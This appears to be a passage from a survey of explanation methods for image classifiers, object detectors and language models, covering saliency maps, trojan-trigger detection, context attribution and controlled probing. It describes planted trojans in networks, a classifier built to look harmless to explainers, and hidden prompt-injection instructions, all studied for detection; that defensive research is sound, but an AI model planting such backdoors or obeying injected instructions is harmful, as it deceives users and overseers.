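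| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a mask of the tag, tag in the picture | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Sound network's map and a mask of the tag, tag in the picture | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps, no tag in the picture | 0.37 | 0.42 |

When the tag was in the picture, both networks' maps marked it, and on the dog photographs the sound network's map matched the tag better than the faulty network's did. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence by itself that a network uses the tag. The probe clearly separated the two networks.

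The last row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning here. The similarity scores are hard to interpret, because the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much. But if a picture has no tag, its map can't mark one, so the user would have to infer the fault from oddities elsewhere.

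The blurred background was hard to find, even for someone who knew about it. Across the three tasks and four gradient methods, the similarity between the faulty network's map and the correct mask never exceeded 0.35. In the 2020 study, a background of sky or bamboo was much easier to detect, perhaps because it contained visible things that a map could mark.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation, which was SmoothGrad maps, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV estimates how much a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

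| Shown with the predictions | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people who had no warning more doubtful of the faulty classifier, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. TCAV requires the user to name the concept first, so this result supports using it to confirm a suspected cue but doesn't show that it can discover an unknown one.

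The study did not test LIME, RISE, occlusion or class activation maps, and its scores may not apply to them. But these methods also mark only parts of the picture they are given, so they can reveal a cue only if the picture contains it.

Combining maps from many pictures is one way to rely less on luck in finding such a picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises how much attribution falls on each kind of meaningful region, so that a region that matters unusually often can stand out. In its tests, the method detected cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures. The cue must still be in the collection and correspond to one of the regions.

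### Marking a cue that the classifier ignores

People often cite the horse classifier's copyright tag as a success for saliency maps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the maps would have marked such a tag anyway. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

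The first network's score for separating the classes fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on test pictures in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so this network relied on the watermark. The second network scored 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks.

Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients but not LIME, RISE or occlusion. When a picture had a watermark, pixels in that area typically got about twice the average attribution, whichever network the maps explained. The watermark had been informative in training for the first network but not for the second. This difference explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67%. Someone who saw the second network's maps could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it used the watermark to recognise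 dogs.

The third network's maps gave the watermark the most attribution, although that network had never seen one in training. This attribution is partly right, because watermarks did affect the network, whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had them. The second network is therefore better evidence that the maps are misleading.

Brightness seems to be part of the reason. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. The networks classified the pictures about as well as before, but two of the five methods now consistently gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present. The input invariance test showed a similar dependence on how colours are coded. Occlusion, RISE and LIME don't multiply by pixel values, so they may be less prone to this error.

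Research cited by Adebayo and colleagues in their 2022 paper shows that someone can cause the opposite error deliberately, by building a classifier that looks harmless when explained by methods that perturb the input.

### Planted triggers

A *trojan* is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a *trigger* appears in the input. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. For example, a small smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Because they chose the triggers, they knew what a tool should find when they tested it.

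They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures with trigger patches and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The score was the Pearson correlation over all pixels:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²],

where aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, mᵢ is its value in the mask, and ā and m̄ are the averages over the picture. The correlation is 1 if the map has one value on the patch and a lower value everywhere else, and around 0 if the map is unrelated to the patch. As a baseline, they used an edge detector.

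Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, the plain gradient and three other methods were only slightly better than the edge detector on average. This is a poor result, because the inputs being explained contained the trigger.

However, even a faithful map can score low on this measure. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture. If the network recognised the smiley by its mouth alone, a faithful map might mark a quarter of the patch and nothing else, and its correlation with the mask would be about 0.48. Occlusion may also have benefited from the kind of fault tested, since a single compact patch caused the wrong answer and covering it would remove the cause. A fault with two interchangeable triggers in the same picture, like the two dogs in the toy example, would be much harder for occlusion to reveal.

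Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with small features, large features and sets of features. They add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find, and that it is unclear how much failing their benchmark should count against a tool. If trojans are easier to find, methods that fail to find them are unlikely to do better on natural faults, unless they failed because of the strict measure.

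Casper and colleagues also point out that tools that analyse existing pictures can reveal only features those pictures contain. Someone who already has pictures with the trigger might learn as much by looking at how the network labels them. To find triggers without such pictures, the researchers tested *feature synthesis*, which generates images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them.

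A thousand people looked at the generated images and had to pick each trigger from eight options. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool reliably helped people recognise triggers that were a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to beat this result. One team set a new record with an improved synthesis method. The organisers also asked entrants to find four secret triggers in the same network, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

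One of the two fully successful entries generated images. The other tested how sensitive the network was to a long list of concepts described in words, and looked for those that affected it much more than a network without trojans. Their success is real evidence of discovery, although the entrants knew that there were four triggers to find. None of the five entries used attribution maps.

### What people learn from a correct map

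Better maps might not be enough, because people also have to interpret them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier whose rule the researchers had chosen. The inputs were wavy curves. A curve belonged to class A if one particular stretch contained an added peak, and to class B if that stretch contained an added valley. Since the curves had many other peaks and valleys, people needed the heat map to find the right stretch.

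Baer and colleagues varied how much of the highlighted area covered that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, and then described its rule.

| Share of the highlighted area in the right place | Average accuracy | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
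| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with fully correct maps, many people did little better than chance, and most described the wrong rule or none. The maps showed them where to look, but not which feature there the classifier was using. People's accuracy was clearly lower when only 70% of the highlighted area was in the right place. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so small differences between methods on a faithfulness test may not matter to users.

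The task was deliberately unfamiliar, and most participants spent only about 12 minutes on it. An engineer with more time and some knowledge of the data would probably do better. In the husky study, people could use their knowledge that snow isn't part of a wolf.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to usefulness, because they correlated with participants' accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. This is a reason for caution about studies such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classifier's answer. *CoAX* (2026) used a more objective task, in which 335 people predicted an AI's decisions on tables of data with or without explanations. But someone can predict a classifier's answers without noticing that it has a bad reason for them.

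None of these user studies had a comparison group that could edit the inputs and rerun the classifier, so they can't show whether people find more of a classifier's faults by using explanations than by spending the same time probing it.

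## Use on object detectors, captioning systems and language models

Every tool described so far explains a single number. A classifier gives that number directly, as the score of one class. An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, a captioning system returns a sentence, and a language model may return several pages. Before applying these tools to such a system, the user has to define a number that represents the part of the output they want to explain.

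### Object detectors

An object detector reports what is in a picture and where. It usually produces many proposals before selecting its final boxes. Each proposal has a position, a list of class probabilities and, in some detectors, an *objectness* score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. This makes it hard to test why a detector drew a box around a particular dog. Masking part of the picture shifts the proposals, so no fixed output corresponds to that box. The highest probability of "dog" anywhere in the picture is also unsuitable, because it may belong to another dog.

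Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with a method called D-RISE. It uses the random masks of RISE, but weights each mask by how well the detector still finds the target. For the target t and a proposal j on the masked picture, the similarity is

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) · cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) · Oⱼ.

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares their class probabilities. Oⱼ is the proposal's objectness score, which D-RISE leaves out if the detector doesn't produce one. The mask's weight is the highest similarity among all the proposals.

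Suppose one proposal on a masked picture overlaps the dog's box with an IoU of 0.8, gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, and has an objectness of 0.9. The cosine is 0.83, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.83 × 0.9, or about 0.60. A second proposal gives "dog" a probability of 1 and has an objectness of 1, but its IoU is only 0.3, so its similarity is 0.3. The mask's weight is the higher of the two similarities, 0.60. Because the factors multiply, a mask gets a low weight unless at least one proposal matches both the dog's box and its class.

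Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid. A picture took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. These times cover every detection in the picture, because the same masked copies are used for all of them. The table gives their results for YOLOv3 on the photo collection MS-COCO.

| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
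|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The comparison somewhat favors D-RISE. The other two methods explained only the class probability of a detection, so on YOLOv3 Grad-CAM marks all objects of similar classes. The deletion and insertion tests also used D-RISE's own similarity measure as the score. The pointing game is better evidence that D-RISE can distinguish one person in a group from another.

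A user can also enter a box and a class by hand as the target, to see what evidence there was for an object that the detector missed. For a missed backpack, the map marked the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector recognised useful features but dropped the object at a later step, perhaps when it discarded overlapping boxes. That is plausible, but a heat map scaled to its own lowest and highest values always has a peak. It is worth checking the size of the weights, because the peak means little if no masked copy produced a proposal much like a backpack.

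One test of D-RISE used a YOLOv3 detector with a deliberately planted fault. Its training pictures had a coloured dot at one corner of every box that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign. When the dot was moved well away from a hydrant, the detector reported a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map marked the dot. When the dot was moved inside the box, the detector drew a narrower box. Moving the dot is a way of probing the detector, and would have exposed the fault without a saliency map.

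The researchers learned more from the maps when they cropped, aligned and averaged them over all detections of a class. The average map for "fire hydrant" had a clear mark in the top left corner, which could have alerted someone who did not know about the dot. The average map for "sink" was bright above the box. The researchers realised only then that the detector was using the tap, which the people who labelled the pictures had not counted as part of the sink.

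In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) review D-RISE and other methods for explaining object detectors, such as BODEM, D-CLOSE and FSOD, but they describe research in this area as scarce.

### Captions

A captioning system usually writes one word at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next word a probability. In the original RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues use this probability as the score:

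f(I, s, wₖ) = P(wₖ | I, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁),

where I is the picture and s the words so far. RISE masks the picture, leaves the words unchanged and weights each mask by the probability of the word wₖ. A caption therefore gets a separate map for each word. For a street scene with the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they show one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". The word need not come from the system's own caption, and they also made a map for "white".

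This was a small illustration with no measurements. It also has the weakness that the earlier words can predict the next one without the picture. After "A horse and", the word "carriage" may be likely even if the whole picture is hidden. The map shows only what the picture adds to those words, which may be almost nothing for a very predictable word.

### Scores for a language model's answer

With a language model, the parts are usually words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. One can delete a part or replace it with a placeholder. If the model only outputs a label, such as "positive" for a film review, the score can be the label's probability or logit, as with any classifier.

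For a longer answer, the usual method is to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would be to produce it from the altered prompt, without generating a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes feeding the model the tokens (words and word fragments) of its original answer and reading off the log-probability of each. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

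Researchers therefore rescale it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token and so doesn't grow just because an answer is long. In the example, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

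Some commercial services do not return these probabilities. A user can instead sample several answers to each altered prompt and measure the share that agree with the original answer. This works for short answers such as a date or "yes", but the estimate is noisy. With 20 samples and a true share of one half, the standard error is about 0.11, so the effect of a minor passage would be too small to detect. Exact agreement is too strict for answers a paragraph long, which need a measure of text similarity and therefore a second model with its own errors.

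Another option is to explain an open model and hope that the closed one behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well attributions from one model matched those from another. For pairs of an open and a hosted model, the median agreement was 0.404 for attributions made by deleting sentences and 0.130 for those made by deleting single words. An open model may give a rough idea of which sentences matter to a closed one, but it is a poor guide to which words do.

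### ContextCite

Deleting one source at a time is occlusion for text, and researchers usually call it *leave-one-out*. It takes one run per source. ContextCite needs fewer, because it fits a LIME-style surrogate to prompts with many sources missing:

1. Keep each source with probability one half and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the log-odds of the original answer given the shortened prompt.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
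4. Use the Lasso to fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from the sources present. The weights are the attributions.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every altered prompt equal weight, no matter how many sources are missing from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weighting identified influential sources better than Kernel SHAP's weighting, especially with few runs.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the Lasso can estimate them because it sets most weights to zero and a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs it needs is known to grow in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k the number that matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure to score single tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues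 found that the procedure predicted the effect of deletions less accurately for words than for sentences, perhaps because more words matter and they depend more on each other.

ContextCite was tested on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 runs of the model per example, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. These were deletion tests, which can favour methods that also work by deleting parts of the input.

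A more practical test used *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction for the model in a document it will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A person who reads the top-ranked sentence can usually see at once that it doesn't belong, as with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

### Four passages, two with the same fact

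Suppose we give a language model four passages and ask it when a bridge opened. Passages A and B both include the opening year, 1932, while C describes the bridge's length and D its designer. The model answers "1932". The log-odds of that answer are 2 (a probability of 0.88) if at least one of A and B is present, and −2 (0.12) if both are missing.

As with occlusion and the two dogs, leave-one-out gives all four passages a score of 0. ContextCite does better, giving A and B a weight of 2 each and C and D a weight of 0, if it uses all 16 combinations of passages and we ignore the Lasso's penalty. But it would give the same weights if A and B each held half of the evidence and the model needed both, as the table shows.

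| | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when A alone is deleted | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in log-odds when A and B are deleted | 4 | 4 |
| Surrogate's weight for A and for B | 2 | 2 |
| Surrogate's weight for C and for D | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the surrogate also predicts log-odds of 3 for the full prompt, but the true value is 2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear surrogate may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on a few altered prompts not used to fit it. More copies make the problem worse. If five passages gave the date, each would get a weight of only 0.25, even though the answer depends entirely on the date. A search engine could easily produce this situation by returning five reports of the same event. With only four passages, running all 16 combinations takes less computation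 and provides more information than running 32 random ones.

The second copy of a fact can also be in the model. If the model learned the opening date in training, deleting both A and B may change little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared attributions before and after further training a model on some of the relevant material. For ContextCite and three other methods applied to LLaMA 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings of passages was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

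Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned the fact. That is a fair complaint for someone checking an answer against its sources. But the further training changed the model, and if it can now answer without the passage, a low score correctly reflects how little the output depends on that passage. A user can't tell from the score whether the passage was irrelevant or supported the answer but wasn't needed.

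### SPEX and ProxySPEX

To distinguish the two columns of the table, an explanation has to include combinations. Let each passage have the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is deleted. The log-odds are then exactly

1 + A + B − AB, if either passage is enough,

−1 + A + B + AB, if both are needed.

The product AB is an *interaction*. Its coefficient is negative for passages that can replace each other and positive for passages that work only together. Any score can be written as such a sum, called its Fourier transform, but n parts have 2ⁿ possible terms. Even with combinations limited to five parts, 100 parts have about 79 million terms.

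SPEX avoids trying them all by assuming that only a few terms are large. It designs its masks so that the results reveal which ones:

1. SPEX ties the parts to eight on/off switches at random, which gives 256 masks. The 256 results yield 256 totals, each the sum of many terms. Because large terms are rare, many of the totals contain only one.
2. It reverses the state of a chosen set of parts in every mask and runs the model again. A term changes sign if that set contains an odd number of its parts.
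3. After several such reversals, the pattern of sign changes identifies the parts in the term. SPEX chooses the sets according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers messages from noisy channels, so it can tolerate some errors.
4. It subtracts the terms it has found from the other totals, which may leave a single large term in some of those, and continues until it finds no more.

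Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of scoring words together with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX shows that the two words matter as a pair. For a question whose answer was spread over three of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked. Across three datasets, its surrogate reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions.

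GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time when given a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Rewriting the story without these words would test this explanation.

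SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this roughly tenfold. They noticed that when an interaction is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too, as with AB, A and B above. Decision trees learn such patterns easily. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks, fits a set of trees to the results and calculates the interactions from the trees, which requires no further runs. About 200 terms are enough to reproduce nearly everything the trees have learned.

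In tests on four collections, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso. With the same number of masks, SPEX found more influential parts than the Lasso on only one of the four, so SPEX can be the worse choice when runs are limited. Butler and colleagues warn that ProxySPEX does poorly if a combination matters but its subsets don't.

A long list of interactions is also hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades explanation methods on five levels of evidence. It rates SPEX, which Yu co-invented, no better than "partial" on any level. Its criticisms are that combinations of words are hard to interpret and that SPEX was tested on few datasets.

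### Long answers, broken text and the cost of runs

Keeping the answer fixed works less well as answers get longer. The score measures whether the model would repeat its exact wording, so it can fall even when the model would have made the same point in other words. Later sentences also depend on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that gives a man's year of birth as 1990 and then his age as 34. The source with his year of birth may get no credit for his age, because the answer's first sentence still contains the year when the source is deleted.

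One remedy is to treat the earlier sentences of the answer as parts too, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does for models that write out their reasoning. The number of runs needed to check such attributions grows with the square of the answer's length. The paper's test removes up to a fifth of the items before each sentence, one at a time, which takes about 2,000 runs for a prompt of 50 sentences and an answer of 100.

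Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. If a sentence about Charlie comes between one about John and one that begins with "He", deleting it makes "He" refer to John. Deleting "never" from "never fails to impress" leaves a grammatical phrase with the opposite meaning, while deleting "fails" leaves an ungrammatical one. A placeholder avoids joining words that were originally apart, but it brings back the fill-value problem, because a chat model may rarely have seen a sentence full of placeholders. Whole documents are the safest parts to delete because they depend least on each other, but deleting them gives the least detailed explanation.

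The cost depends heavily on what one wants to know.

| Method | Parts | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 98 sentences | 98 |
| ContextCite | 98 sentences | 32 |
| ProxySPEX | 100 parts | about 2,000 |
| SPEX | 100 parts | about 20,000 |

If the probabilities are hidden and each run has to be repeated 20 times, ContextCite needs 640 calls and SPEX needs 400,000. The runs can be done in parallel, and ContextCite can reuse the same 32 to explain every statement in an answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out by scoring large blocks of text before the sentences within them, and by using a smaller model in place of the one being explained. The attributions become less faithful as the substitute model gets smaller.

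Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out effect to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough as parts of the prompt gradually fade. The method also needs the model's gradients, so it can't explain a model behind a commercial interface. Because it still estimates leave-one-out effects, the two passages that give the bridge's opening date would still score close to zero.

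## Probing compared with the formal tools, and when each is preferred

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can replace the snow in a photograph and run the classifier again. This takes only one more run per photograph and doesn't require a score for every part of the picture. But the edit can change the label for reasons unrelated to snow, so a careless probe can mislead as badly as a poor map of those scores.

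### What a sound probe needs

A sound probe starts with a testable guess, such as "this classifier labels photographs 'wolf' because of the snow". The edit should change the snow and nothing else. A control edit of equal size shows how often the label changes merely because the photograph was edited. The tester applies both edits to many photographs by a fixed rule and compares the two results for each one.

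In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 photographs "wolf", all taken in snow. We use a generative model to replace the snow with grass. As a control, the same model replaces the same area with different snow, so both versions contain whatever flaws the model adds. The label changes in 34 photographs with the grass and in 5 with the new snow, including 3 where it changes with both.

| | New snow changes the label | New snow leaves the label | Total |
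|---|---|---|---|
| Grass changes the label | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Grass leaves the label | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two edits had the same effect on 67 photographs, which therefore don't help to separate them. In the other 33, only the grass changed the label 31 times and only the new snow did so twice. If both edits were equally disruptive, each of these 33 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 2 would be

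p = 2 · [C(33, 0) + C(33, 1) + C(33, 2)] / 2³³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

This is the exact McNemar test for paired yes-or-no results. The size of the effect also matters. The grass changed 29 more labels per hundred than the control, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 39. Two thirds of the photographs kept the label "wolf" without snow, so snow can't be the only thing the classifier uses.

The conclusion depends on the control result. Suppose the new snow had changed 30 labels, including 20 that the grass also changed. Then 14 labels would have changed only with the grass and 10 only with the new snow, giving a p of about 0.54. The 34 labels changed by the grass would then be poor evidence that snow matters.

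Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1% of the answers. Without the second test, the first would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

The amount of text the control changes also matters. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the text of some clinical notes, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers to one question, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore made each control change as much text as the real edit did. They then repeated an earlier study that had reported that language models react to gender and writing style in such notes. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for one change of style on the smaller of two models. With only 100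 notes, the tests could have missed small effects, so this doesn't prove that gender has no effect.

They also checked that their method could detect an obvious effect, which makes a null result from it much more convincing. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the small model changed its answer 87% of the time.

Counting changed labels can miss real effects, so comparing scores is better when the classifier provides them. In another test, a model classified short biographies as describing professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the scores varied so widely between biographies that the swap changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than the control did.

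### Edits that change too much

Replacing snow with grass also makes the picture darker and greener. If the classifier responds to any light background, this probe will wrongly seem to confirm that it recognises snow. Replacing the snow with pale sand would help to show whether the classifier responds to snow or to any light background. Edits to text can also change more than intended. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists common ways in which two supposedly equivalent prompts differ, such as asking for one example instead of a list, or writing for a child instead of a graduate student.

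Generative models make edits easy to produce, but someone has to check them. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests automatic reviewers by using a language model to insert reasoning errors into papers. Its controls are harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling. People judged whether each inserted error affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and changed no more than necessary. They disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions, so even careful readers can't always tell what an edit has changed.

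Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process of finding properties that affect a language model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its written reasoning. One language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and proposed properties that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the property and one without. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed properties because the edits also changed something else. For the rest, the researchers ran seven 2025 models on up to 2,500 pairs. They used McNemar's test to compare how often only the version with the property succeeded and how often only the version without it did.

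Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain properties, and their method detected 34 of the 40.

The study didn't use a reworded control, but its comparison partly makes up for this. A meaningless change of wording should turn rejections into approvals about as often as the reverse, so its effects should roughly cancel out. They won't cancel if, for instance, the version with the property is always one sentence longer. The method also can't find a property that is missing from the first language model's output, which is the main weakness of probing in general.

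### Contrast sets and CheckList

Preparing a collection of edits in advance makes probing depend less on a single tester's imagination. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test examples in small ways that usually change the correct answer. For example, a sentence about two dogs in a photograph might become one about three. The original and its edited copies form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every example right. The experts worked without looking at any model's answers, so that their edits would not target one model's quirks.

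The table gives four of their ten results, in percent.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging statements about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Classifying film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Judging whether a text supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited film reviews weren't simply harder, because people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

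The last row shows how such edits can reveal what a model relies on. The final phrase modifies "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders", but "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". Random guessing would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time. The model did so only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it usually gave both sentences the same answer and largely ignored how the phrase ended.

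Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model has failed to learn a rule but can't confirm that it has learned one, because nobody can write every possible edit. For most tasks, each edit took one to three minutes.

LIME's lead author and colleagues also developed CheckList, which covers more kinds of test (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*). It combines a list of language skills, such as handling negation or names, with three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* uses many simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A *directional test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

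The table shows how often a supposedly harmless change to a tweet altered the rating from commercial sentiment-rating services and moved that rating's probability by more than 0.1.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| One place name for another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| One person's name for another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
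| A random link or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

The paper presents each row as a separate test, but the first row can serve as a rough control for the next two. For Google and Amazon, changing a place name was only slightly more disruptive than changing a neutral word, and for Microsoft it was less disruptive. The services were clearly unstable when the researchers tested them in 2019, but these results are weak evidence that the services treated particular places as good or bad.

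Other tests revealed faults that a map of word importance can't show. All three services failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A model that judged whether two questions had the same meaning treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates, and it failed every test of this kind. The two questions contain the same words, and LIME weights each word but not their order.

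Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a language model. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those with a list of skills to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates for generating examples found 6.2. Everyone could edit inputs and nobody had attribution maps, so the study shows that guidance improves probing but doesn't compare probing with LIME.

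### LIME against greedy word removal

*Greedy removal* is an automatic form of probing that deletes the most influential words one after another. The LIME paper tests LIME against a version that deletes at most ten words.

For the first test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. Greedy removal found far fewer on decision trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

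The same happens with the toy classifier f, so greedy removal's first choice is arbitrary. If it removes a or b first, it finds the other in the next step. In a review of 200 different words, it could delete ten irrelevant ones and stop. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once. LIME also used 15,000 altered copies of each review, while greedy removal would need at most about 2,000 for a review of that length.

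The second test simulated users who distrust a random quarter of all words and must decide which predictions to trust. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting all the distrusted words changed the label. Each method received an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 100. On book reviews, LIME scored between 94 and 97 for the four types of classifier, and greedy removal scored between 45 and 54.

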